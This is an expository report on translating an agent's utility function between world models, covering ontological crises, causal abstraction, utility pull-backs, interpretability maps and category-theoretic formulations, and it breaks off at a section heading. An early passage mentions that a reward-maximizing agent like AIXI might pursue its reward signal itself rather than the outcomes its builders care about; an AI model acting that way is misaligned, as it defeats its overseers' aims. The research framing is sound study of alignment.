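# Alternatives to variable-based causal models for translating values between world models

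## What does it mean to carry a value from one causal model to another?

An agent, whether a person or a program, uses a model of the world to choose its actions. The things and properties that the model uses to describe the world are its ontology, and the agent's goals usually refer to them, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees or keeping patients comfortable. A better model may describe the same world in terms of other things, and a goal stated in the old terms may then have no clear meaning in the new model. Value translation is the attempt to fix this by taking a utility function (a rule that assigns each state of a model a number for how good it is) defined on one world model and restating it so that it applies to another.

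The question arises in AI safety because programmers can only write down goals in terms they understand, while a capable system will probably change the model it started with. Most of the mathematics for relating two models comes from a different field, the study of cause and effect, where researchers ask when a coarse model and a detailed model describe the same system. Few of these researchers had values in mind, but their work is still the most developed account of what a translation would have to do.

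### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when its original goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. The agent cannot make plans until it has settled what the goal now means. In the paper's example, an agent taught classical physics wants to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function therefore depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them at all.

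People go through something similar. The LessWrong forum's entry on *ontological crisis* describes a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on that view of life. The problem is also called ontology identification. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), uses that term for many problems of varying difficulty, including a large group that involves changes of granularity.

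An agent can often revise its causal beliefs without having to translate its values, because the variables it cares about stay the same. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, only to find that people had started to breed them. He was wrong about the bounty's effects, but his model included the number of cobras in the city both before and after the discovery, and he wanted that number low throughout. In the paper's formal model, the agent revises the causal links between variables, while the list of variables, which includes utility, stays fixed.

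One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility on the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, tries to maximize the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and an agent might pursue the signal itself.

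### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's proposal covers what he calls finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes. M₀(x) and M₁(x) are the matrices of transition probabilities under action x in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are the corresponding matrices of observation probabilities.

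The aim is to find a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states. If U is the utility function on the old states, then U∘φ (apply φ first, then U) is a utility function on the new states. φ is stochastic, so it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of U over that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest to making the two models the same model under different labels. He introduces a second map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, predict the effect of action x with the old model, and translate the result back. The outcome should be about what the new model predicts directly:

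φ⁻¹ M₀(x) φ ≈ M₁(x)

The same should hold with the models swapped. Both models should also predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program searched from random starting values and got stuck in several different local optima. The best of ten runs mapped each new end to the matching old end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third.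 It mapped the new middle square, which has no obvious counterpart, to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stop one square short, because the corridor is longer than it thought. The example is easy for the method because the one valuable square has an exact counterpart. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would get utility 1 and the middle square 0.496, because the search split the middle square between two old ones, not because of anything the agent valued.

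De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that the computation becomes unmanageable for large ontologies. He assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or models whose time steps differ in length. The method also separates uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggests that one could drop this distinction by using a single model with utilities for only some of its states and letting the agent generalize to the rest, but he offers no rule for how it should generalize.

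He also asks for efficient ways to map "larger, structured ontologies" to one another. The squares of his corridor have no inner structure, but most useful models describe a state by the values of many variables. Causal models are the standard way to represent how those variables depend on one another.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and independent noise. In the fuller definition that Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, uses, it has four parts: the variables that the model explains, a noise variable for each of them, a function for each that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Arrows drawn from causes to effects may not form a loop. (Zennaro lets the noise variables depend on one another. Independence is the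 simpler case, and it is enough here.)

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x and lets the rest of the model respond. It replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X=x. If nurses treat the sickest patients first, the treated patients may well be less comfortable than the untreated ones, even though do(treatment) makes patients more comfortable.

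In an invented example, the staff of a hospital ward model a patient with two variables, treatment T and comfort C, each 0 or 1. They know from experience that an untreated patient is comfortable with probability 0.25 and a treated one with probability 0.81. A new model has T and two nerve signals, N₁ and N₂, each low or high, but no variable for comfort. Each signal is high with probability 0.5 without treatment and 0.1 with it, independently of the other signal. Comfort in the old model turns out to be the condition in which both signals are low.

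| N₁ | N₂ | C | Probability without treatment | Probability with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| low | high | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| high | low | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| high | high | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first row reproduces the two numbers that the staff already had.

### The consistency condition

The C column of the table is the main part of an abstraction map, a function τ from the states of a detailed model to the states of a coarser one. In the ward example, τ maps each triple (T, N₁, N₂) to a pair (T, C), so it sends eight states to four. Like de Blanc's φ, τ goes from the new model to the old one.

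Any function from detailed states to coarse ones is a candidate for τ, and most are useless. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, supplied the test that later work builds on. Alongside τ there has to be a second map, ω, which pairs each allowed intervention on the detailed model with one on the coarse model. For every allowed intervention i, the two models must then agree:

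τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i))

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then use τ to translate the resulting probabilities into coarse terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, say that both routes must give the same result. An abstraction map that meets this condition is a causal abstraction. The ward example meets it for do(T=0) and do(T=1), since both routes give 0.25 in one case and 0.81 in the other.

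Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, a model that fails this condition. Experiments with diets gave contradictory results, with higher cholesterol raising the risk in some studies and lowering it in others. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a bad map between the detailed and coarse models. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they raise the total equally but have opposite effects on risk. No coarse model with total cholesterol as its only cause can match both diets.

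Whether the ward's τ is a causal abstraction depends on which interventions are on the list. Suppose a drug could force N₁ low and leave N₂ alone. An untreated patient would be comfortable with probability 0.5, and a treated one with probability 0.9. No intervention on C in the old model has that effect, because setting C makes comfort either certain or impossible. So τ is a causal abstraction only if this drug is off the list. A drug that forces N₁ high causes no trouble, because it matches do(C=0). Beckers and Halpern meet the same difficulty in a model of 99 voters, which they coarsen into the vote totals of three groups of 33. Advertisements act on both levels in the same way, but it is unclear what intervention on the totals would match forcing voter 3 to vote yes.

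Beckers and Halpern also found the 2017 condition too easy to satisfy. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model puts all its probability on a single setting of the noise, then two unrelated models count as transformations of each other. They first require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the detailed model's noise. They then require τ to reach every coarse state and to determine which interventions correspond, so that nobody can choose ω to hide a mismatch. In constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most common in practice, the modeller sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. The ward has this form, with T as one group and the two signals as the other.

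### The pull-back of a utility function

Let U be the agent's utility function on the coarse, old model. The pull-back of U along τ is U∘τ, a utility function on the detailed, new model. It gives each new state the utility of the old state that τ maps it to.

If τ is defined on every state of the new model, the pull-back always exists, because U can be applied to whatever τ returns. This is true whether or not τ meets the causal condition. Even a badly chosen τ yields a pull-back, so the existence of one doesn't show that τ is a good choice. Zennaro reports that all work up to 2022 defined τ on every detailed outcome. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) allows τ to be partial, and the pulled-back utility is undefined on any state that τ leaves out.

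The causal condition also ensures that the two models rank the allowed interventions the same way. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) describes an agent who ranks interventions by the expected utility of the complete states they lead to. Suppose the agent uses the pull-back in the new model. Its expected utility under do(i) is the sum, over all detailed states s, of P(s)·U(τ(s)). Grouping the detailed states by the coarse state z they map to turns this into the sum, over all z, of U(z) times the total probability of z's group. By the consistency condition, that total equals the probability of z in the coarse model under do(ω(i)). Both models therefore give every allowed intervention the same expected utility.

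On the ward, let U be 1 for a comfortable patient and 0 otherwise. The pull-back of U is 1 when both signals are low and 0 in the other three cases. In both models, the expected value is 0.81 with treatment and 0.25 without. The models still agree if we subtract a penalty for treating. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the value of treatment to 0.61, which is still above 0.25, and in both models the staff should stop treating once the penalty exceeds 0.56.

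The agreement holds only if the new model uses the pulled-back values. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of models that each have their own rewards, and proved that even an exact abstraction can then map the best action in one model to an inferior one in the other. Suppose an outcome can be bad, middling or excellent, worth 0, 1 and 10 in the detailed model but 0, 1 and 2 in the coarse one. A safe action always gives the middling outcome, while a gamble gives the excellent one with probability 0.2 and the bad one otherwise. The gamble has a higher expected reward than the safe action in the detailed model (2 against 1) but a lower one in the coarse model (0.4 against 1), although the two models agree on every probability. Zennaro and colleagues also show that the abstraction preserves the best action if the causal mismatch and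 the reward mismatch add up to at most half the gap between the best action and the next best. A pull-back makes the reward mismatch zero by construction.

Going from the detailed model to the coarse one is harder. Let V be a utility function on detailed states. It carries over to the coarse model only if V = U∘τ for some utility function U on coarse states. This requires V to give the same value to any two states that τ merges, because U assigns only one value to each coarse state. If V meets this condition, U can assign each coarse state the value that its detailed states share. On the ward, τ merges a patient with one high signal and a patient with two. If a doctor learned the new model first and thinks that two high signals are worse than one, no utility function on T and C can express that preference.

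The causal condition can merge outcomes that an agent values differently. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, show this for an earlier procedure that merges outcomes whenever they are equally probable under every intervention. In their example, the intervention is what a person smokes and the outcome is age at death. Death before 50 and death after 90 each have probability 0.026 for Marlboro smokers, 0.024 for smokers of other brands and 0.001 for non-smokers, so the procedure puts them in one category. But for the Marlboro smoker in the example, the early death has a utility of −950 and the late one 2,150. Kinney and Watson instead merge two outcomes only when the agent values them equally under every intervention, so somebody has to know the utilities before drawing the map.

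## What does a map between variables fail to carry?

The pull-back works in the ward example because comfort depends on only two signals, there is one patient, the two models agree exactly, and somebody has already supplied τ. Much of what people value is harder to translate. Researchers have described problems with the harder cases in separate literatures, from causal statistics to the study of neural networks, but no source lists them together. The names and numbering below are this report's own, and another author might well divide the problems differently.

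| | Obstruction | What goes wrong | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic overlap | One variable is a function of others in the same description | Each variable can be set separately, and each coarse variable has detailed variables of its own |
| 2 | Changing population | The things valued appear, vanish or are unknown in number | The list of variables is finite and fixed in advance |
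| 3 | Variable choice | Nothing in the formalism says which variables, or which map, are the right ones | Both models and τ are given |
| 4 | Dependence on process | The value concerns how a state came about as well as the state | Utility depends only on the state |
| 5 | Feedback | The quantities valued influence one another in loops | The arrows form no loop |
| 6 | Inexact fit | The two models agree only approximately | Both routes in the consistency condition give equal probabilities |
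| 7 | Missing counterpart | The new model contains nothing that plays the role of the thing valued | τ can compute every coarse variable from detailed ones |

### Six of the obstructions on the ward

Suppose the staff add comfort C to the new model and keep the signals N₁ and N₂ beside it. This is deterministic overlap, since the signals already settle what C is. Setting C to 1 while both signals are high describes a patient who is comfortable and, by the definition of comfort, not comfortable. Setting C to 0 could mean forcing either signal high, or both. (For some overlapping sets of variables, there is a proof that no causal graph fits them.)

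Maps between models have the same problem. Constructive abstraction and several related definitions build each coarse variable from a separate group of detailed variables, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls a "disjoint variable alignment". For example, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2023) groups the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into one coarse variable, calories, which is 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein. A dietitian who wants patients to get plenty of protein on few calories needs both calories and protein as variables, but both depend on the grams of protein, so they can't come from disjoint groups. She could instead use protein and the calories from everything else, and calculate total calories inside her utility function. This preserves what she values, but "raise the calories" is still ambiguous, because adding either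 fat or protein would do it.

Patients also come and go. If utility is the number of comfortable patients, the variables C₁ to C₅ suit Monday's five patients. After one discharge and two admissions on Tuesday, one variable no longer refers to anyone, and the two new patients have no variables. Using one variable per bed works as long as the ward never has more patients than beds and it doesn't matter which patient is which. But if the staff want each patient's pain to fall over their stay, bed variables don't follow a patient who moves from bed 3 to bed 7. A radar operator has a harder problem because she doesn't know how many aircraft produced the blips.

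Whether a patient consented to a treatment depends on the order of events, which a map between variables can lose. Let K be 1 if a signed consent form is on file. Suppose one patient signs at nine and is treated at ten, while another is treated at nine and signs at ten. If their signals match, both end the day in the same state, so τ maps them to the same coarse state and U assigns them the same number, even though only the first patient agreed beforehand. An extra variable can encode the order of events, but how much this complicates the model depends on how much of the history matters.

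Suppose there is feedback, so that calm staff make patients comfortable and comfortable patients keep the staff calm. Let S be 1 if the staff are calm and C be 1 if patients are comfortable, and 0 otherwise. The simplest equations are C = S and S = C. Both variables can then be 0 or both can be 1, so the expected utility is undefined until someone specifies which solution occurs. If the staff instead relaxed their attention whenever patients were comfortable, we might have C = S and S = 1 − C, which has no solution. Zennaro lists the absence of loops among the assumptions that the published definitions share, though he notes that Rubenstein and colleagues don't strictly need it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention a remedy that suits some systems, unravelling the loop through time. Comfort at nine then affects the staff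 at ten, who affect comfort at eleven. The new model has a comfort variable for every hour instead of a single one, and the staff have to decide which hours count.

Even a slightly inexact fit can reverse a decision. Suppose that under treatment each signal is high with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1. A treated patient then has a 0.7744 chance of comfort in the new model, against 0.81 in the old one. The penalty at which the staff should stop treating falls from 0.56 to about 0.52, so at a penalty of 0.54 treatment is the better choice under the old model and stopping is better under the new one. Work on this problem is well under way, and includes the bound by Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues and "graded faithfulness", which Geiger (2025) formalizes and which lets a match hold to a degree.

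A closer fit may not always be better, either. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in would fit the network perfectly, but by that algorithm's standard the answer would no longer be a mistake. The same goes for values. If the staff have been wrongly counting some sedated patients as comfortable, a perfect map will carry the error into the new model.

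The last case is a value with no counterpart in the new model. Suppose the old model has a variable H for whether a patient's four humours are in balance, and the staff care about this for its own sake. Nothing in the new model's nerve signals corresponds to H. Zennaro points out that some definitions allow coarse variables that no detailed variable explains, so a causal abstraction may still exist. But the utility function U takes H as an input, so τ has to assign H an arbitrary value, perhaps a constant. If U adds the worth of balanced humours to the worth of comfort, the choice of constant doesn't affect the staff's preferences, and they in effect stop caring about humours. If U counts comfort only in patients whose humours are in balance, setting H to 0 makes every state of the new model worthless, while setting it to 1 leaves comfort as the only thing of value. The believer who loses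 faith faces a choice of this kind, and the causal condition doesn't settle it.

### The reply that anything can be a variable

A defender of variables can answer much of this by adding more variables. If the order of consent and treatment matters, the model can include a variable that is 1 when consent came first. If the number of comfortable patients matters, the model can include that number.

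The reply is correct as far as it goes. Each complete history that a model allows specifies who was present and what happened when. A property assigns a value to each history, and so does a variable, so every property of a history can serve as a variable. The utility function is one such property, so a single variable, "how good things are", could describe the whole ward without leaving out any value that depends on the history.

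Critics of variables often conflate the claim that variables cannot express a certain value at all with the claim that they can express it only if somebody adds a variable for the purpose. The reply refutes the first claim, except where the histories lack the relevant distinction, as with the humours. The defenders who make this reply concede the second claim, and most of the difficulty lies there.

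An added variable is usually a function of variables that were there before, which brings back deterministic overlap. Geiger and colleagues avoid the overlap through what they call translation, which replaces the old variables with new ones that carry exactly the same information. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One version computes whether the first pair match and whether the second pair match, then checks that the two answers agree. The other computes whether the first pair match and, directly from all four objects, the final answer. Each version's values determine the other's, so the two are translations of each other. But setting "the first pair match" by hand in the first version corresponds to replacing two mechanisms at once in the second. The new variable is legitimate, but intervening on it may require an awkward combination of changes that nobody would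 have thought of as a single action.

Adding the variable to the new model also requires the translation we were looking for. The staff can add comfort to the nerve model only if they already know that it means two low signals. And once any function of the history can be a variable, we need a reason to pick "both signals low" over all the others. So the reply turns a changing population and dependence on process into problems of overlap and variable choice. That is some progress, since there are now fewer kinds of problem, but more now depends on choosing the right variables.

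### Variable choice and the non-linear representation dilemma

A different map, τ′, counts a treated patient as comfortable when both signals are low, and an untreated patient as comfortable when both are high. Without treatment, both signals are high with probability 0.25, which matches the old model's probability of comfort without treatment. τ′ therefore meets the consistency condition for do(T=0) and do(T=1), as the ward's own τ does, and its pull-back gives both actions the same expected utility.

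The two maps give different predictions when the new model offers a new action, such as giving an untreated patient the drug that forces N₁ high. The patient's chance of comfort drops to 0 under τ but rises to 0.5 under τ′. If treatment carries a penalty of 0.4, treating is worth 0.41 and doing nothing is worth 0.25. Both are less than 0.5, so staff who had adopted τ′ would give everyone the drug.

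Constructive abstraction rules out τ′, because τ′ computes comfort from T as well as from the signals, but it doesn't rule out every rival map. Suppose the new model also records whether the patient's pupils are small, which happens with probability 0.25 without treatment and 0.81 with it, independently of the signals. A map that identifies comfort with small pupils is a constructive abstraction, and staff who relied on it to make patients comfortable would give them eye drops that shrink the pupils.

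*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the map between a given detailed model and a given coarse one is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) reports that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the detailed model each coarse variable is located. Xia and Bareinboim call the existing definitions of abstraction "declarative", meaning that one can check whether the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both are given. In practice neither model is available, and the right variables "may not always be clear".

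Some researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by comparing two causal models. The detailed model is the network, with its neurons as variables, and the coarse model is an algorithm that they suspect the network follows. They look for a map φ that re-expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates without losing information, so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. To test φ, they run the network on one input, replace one variable's coordinates with their values from another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most of this work uses a linear φ, usually a rotation.

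Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions (for swaps between values that real inputs can produce):

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer sends two different inputs to the same internal state.
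3. At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof requires little of the network. Because the inputs are countable, φ can encode the identity of the whole input in every coordinate. A swap then produces a mixture of coordinates that no real input would produce, and we can choose where φ sends that mixture. For each mixture, we compute the algorithm's answer and pick an unused internal state from which the network gives that answer. In effect, φ contains the algorithm as a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues compare this construction to extreme overfitting.

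A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so the paper also reports experiments that trained maps on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The maps linked Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm whose one inner variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the maps' accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they fail assumption 5. On small random networks for a task that involves comparing pairs of vectors, the best maps exceeded 80% accuracy.

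Another experiment used a network trained to hold the intermediate steps of the formula "(a and b) or (b and c)" in its second layer, so the right answer was known in advance. The formula "b and (a or c)" always gives the same result but has different intermediate steps. Linear maps matched the network to the first formula almost perfectly, but to the second with an accuracy of only about 0.75. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared.

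No map could match the algorithm that copies the first input, and accuracy stayed near 50%. The authors attribute this to the non-linear map's limited capacity, because it could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but not the full 1.28 million. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, no map worked on the random language model, while the non-linear map remained perfect on the trained one.

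Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss whatever a network encodes in other ways, but if they allow all maps, they learn almost nothing from a match.

Linear maps can also mislead. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carried one in two-digit addition in the model Llama 3.1 8B. If a map has found it, using the map to replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did this poorly, but a slightly more flexible linear map did it well. Yet when the team erased the two dimensions that map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The small drop is strong evidence that the map hadn't found the carry the model uses, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for erased parts. The map had joined a direction that registers whether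 a sum needs a carry to an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. In another model, the same method appeared to find a rule that men take singular verbs and women plural ones.

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but deny that it is a disaster. In their view, a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm for which such a map exists, because anyone with the map could control the network accordingly. But a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with untried inputs, and a contrived map won't. The experiment with new names supports their view. The presentation *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that the subject matter should narrow the choice of maps, so that those for language models would have to fit what linguists know about grammar.

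Testing a map on new cases works well for explaining a network, but it helps less with translating values. In the sentence task, the researchers know the right answer for a new name, so they can see when a map fails. On the ward, τ and τ′ first differ on the drug that forces N₁ high. To reject τ′ on that evidence, the staff would already have to know whether the drug makes patients uncomfortable. They may be able to ask a patient, but an agent whose new model departs further from the old one may have nobody to ask.

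### What counts as removing an obstruction

Since anything can be a variable, anyone can claim that a framework handles consent or a changing population. A stricter test requires a definition that covers the difficult case, a theorem that uses the definition, and a worked case in which a value is translated from one model to the other. The pull-back passes this test for the easy problem it was meant for. Its definition is U∘τ, its theorem is that the expected utilities are equal, and its worked case is the one-patient ward.

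A framework that supplies only the definition restates the obstruction. A theorem alone is not enough either, because, as the dilemma shows, it may only prove that the definition is easy to satisfy. To pass the test for consent, a framework would need a map from the new model's histories to the old model's and a proof that the map respects the order of events under interventions. It would also need a worked example of a hospital ward in which the translated values favor the case of a patient who signed before treatment over that of one who signed afterwards, without anyone having written that preference into the new model by hand.

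## What does category theory add to causal abstraction?

Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes that can be joined end to end, can improve on a plain map between variables by keeping the variables and describing the map better. A causal model consists of such processes, since each mechanism turns the values of a variable's causes into a value that other mechanisms can use. Translations also have to join up, because an agent may change its model more than once. Since 2019, several groups have rebuilt causal abstraction on this basis. Their work removes one obstruction, inexact fit, and makes some of the others easier to describe exactly.

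### A causal model as a functor

A category consists of objects and processes between them. A process from A to B and a process from B to C combine into a process from A to C, and every object has a process that changes nothing. In the category FStoch, the objects are finite sets, and a process from X to Y is a stochastic matrix. This is a table of probabilities with a column for each element of X and a row for each element of Y, in which every column adds up to 1. We combine two processes by multiplying their matrices.

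Researchers usually draw such processes as string diagrams, with a wire for each variable and a box for each mechanism. Splitting a wire copies its value so that it can feed two boxes, and ending a wire discards its value. Categories that allow this copying and discarding are called Markov categories.

A causal graph determines which wires and boxes are available for building diagrams. At first the boxes contain no numbers, so the diagrams show only what feeds into what. These diagrams are the model's syntax, and they form their own category. A functor is a map between two systems of composable processes that preserves composition. Here it assigns each wire the set of values its variable can take, and each box a stochastic matrix. The matrices for the single boxes then determine the matrix for every diagram built from them.

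A causal model over finite sets is a functor of this kind, with the noise absorbed into the probabilities. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) credits this result to *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2019). The surgery is an intervention, in which we set a variable by cutting out its box and feeding the chosen value into the wire that is left.

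### The ward as a commuting square

In the ward's nerve model, a matrix F leads from treatment to the two signals. The map τ leads from the signals to comfort, and its matrix contains only zeros and ones because no chance is involved. With L for low and H for high, the product τF is:

```
        LL LH HL HH       T=0   T=1          T=0   T=1
C=1   [  1  0  0  0 ]   [ 0.25  0.81 ]     [ 0.25  0.81 ]
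C=0   [  0  1  1  1 ] × [ 0.25  0.09 ]  =  [ 0.75  0.19 ]
                        [ 0.25  0.09 ]
                        [ 0.25  0.01 ]
```

The result is G, the old model's matrix from treatment to comfort. Translating treatment changes nothing here, so translating first and then running the old mechanism also gives G. When the two routes agree like this, we say the square formed by the four maps commutes. A natural transformation is a family of maps, one for each variable, that makes every such square commute.

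This is the consistency condition in another notation, but the notation has a practical advantage, which is that squares can be joined. Suppose that comfort affects some later variable D, through a matrix K in the old model and a matrix H in the new one, and that the square for this second step commutes too, so that τH = Kτ. (Each τ here is the map for the variable in question.) Then

τ(HF) = (τH)F = (Kτ)F = K(τF) = KGτ

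and the square for the whole path from treatment to D commutes without a separate check.

### From Otsuka and Saigo to Englberger and Dhami

Otsuka and Saigo (2022) had already used natural transformations to compare causal models. In their definition, a map between the graphs sends each detailed variable to a coarse one, and comes with a translation of values. Englberger and Dhami object that this can't straightforwardly handle merging variables. On the ward, both N₁ and N₂ would go to C, so we would need separate maps to comfort from N₁ alone and from N₂ alone, but a patient's comfort depends on both signals. The definition also doesn't easily allow leaving out an intermediate step, because no graph map of the required kind turns A → B → C into A → C.

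Englberger and Dhami reverse the map between the graphs. They map each coarse mechanism to a diagram of detailed mechanisms, so the box for comfort becomes a diagram containing the boxes for both signals. A natural transformation still maps values from the detailed model to the coarse one. They state a theorem that this definition is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which the two models give the same effects for every intervention after translation.

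The theorem is wrong as stated. Its proof assumes that there is only one diagram from one set of variables to another if each box may appear at most once. Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that even a graph with a single arrow, X → Y, has two diagrams from X to Y. One takes the value of X that we supply and computes Y. The other discards that value, draws a new X from its usual distribution, and computes Y from that. On the ward, the first diagram gives the effect of do(T). The second gives the chance of comfort for the ward's average patient, whichever value of T we supply. If the ward treats half of its patients, that chance is 0.53.

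Lorenz and Tull repair the definition by allowing only diagrams that correspond to a genuine intervention. The repaired definition is sound, but it covers fewer abstractions than Englberger and Dhami intended.

### Models with queries

Whether two models match depends on which questions we ask of them, as we saw with the drug that forces N₁ low. Lorenz and Tull therefore give each model a list of queries alongside its variables and mechanisms. A query is a question whose answer is a matrix computed from the model. For an abstract query, such as "what happens if we set T?", we cut out the box for T and leave the wire open. For a concrete query, such as "what happens if we set T to 1?", we also put the value 1 on that wire. The consistency condition must hold for each matched pair of queries.

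The matching can go in either direction. In a downward abstraction, every coarse query has a detailed counterpart, so that "what happens if we set comfort?" becomes "what happens if we set both signals?". In an upward abstraction, a map goes from detailed queries to coarse ones and may leave some out. It sends do(N₁=low, N₂=low) to do(C=1), and the other three settings of both signals to do(C=0). It leaves out the drug that forces only N₁ low. Most earlier definitions turn out to be special cases that differ in their choice of queries:

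| Earlier notion | Queries on which the models must agree | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation (Rubenstein and colleagues) | A chosen list of concrete interventions | Upward |
| Constructive abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | Setting any group of coarse variables | Downward |
| Interchange abstraction (Geiger and colleagues) | Setting variables to the values they take on other inputs | Downward |
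| Counterfactual abstraction (Xia and Bareinboim) | Several what-if questions about one case with the same noise | Downward |

Researchers had presented all of these as upward abstractions. Lorenz and Tull think the downward form is more basic, because putting particular values into its open wires automatically produces an upward abstraction. The downward form also suits an agent that wants to keep its values, because every plan the agent could state in the old terms still has a meaning in the new model. But neither form has to cover actions that only the new model describes, which are the actions on which the ward's τ and its rival τ′ disagree.

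Both kinds of abstraction compose. If τ₁ is an abstraction from a third model to the second, and τ₂ from the second to the first, then τ₂∘τ₁ is an abstraction from the third to the first. Pulling U back along τ₂∘τ₁ gives U∘τ₂∘τ₁, the same result as pulling it back along τ₂ and then τ₁. An agent can therefore revise its model repeatedly and translate its values at each revision without keeping the original model. De Blanc's method doesn't guarantee that direct and stepwise translations agree, because it searches for a new map for each pair of models, and the best map from the third to the first may not be the composite of the other two.

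Lorenz and Tull also extend the definition to quantum circuits, which are not causal models in the usual sense. There, τ can be a measurement that turns a quantum state into the value of an ordinary variable. This is relevant to de Blanc's agent, which replaces its classical model with a quantum one. If U is a utility function on the ordinary variable, its pull-back assigns each quantum state the average of U over the possible measurement results. The extension doesn't yet cover quantum causal models in general, and someone still has to find the measurement that corresponds to what the agent values.

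### Distributed abstractions

Constructive abstraction requires each coarse variable to have detailed variables of its own. Researchers often find that no group of neurons in a neural network corresponds to a concept, although some combination of many neurons' activities does. Lorenz and Tull handle this by re-encoding the detailed variables, as Sutter and colleagues' φ does for a network layer, and then applying an ordinary constructive abstraction to the new coordinates.

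Suppose a neurologist cares whether the two signals match. We can replace the pair (N₁, N₂) with (N₁, M), where M is 1 if the signals match and 0 otherwise, and still recover N₂. We can then set M to 1 while leaving N₁ alone, which makes N₂ copy N₁. This is a legitimate intervention, but it gives N₂ a new mechanism rather than a fixed value.

Abstractions like this bear on Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that, under mild conditions, any abstraction that covers every coarse intervention must be constructive. Englberger and Dhami propose counterexamples with re-encoded variables. Lorenz and Tull consider the question still open, because the conjecture assumes that interventions on the detailed model also set variables to fixed values.

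The re-encoding must not create loops among the arrows, and it must keep the model's inputs separate from its other variables. The re-encoding can be arbitrarily complicated, so the definition doesn't exclude the lookup-table maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues.

### Checking one mechanism at a time

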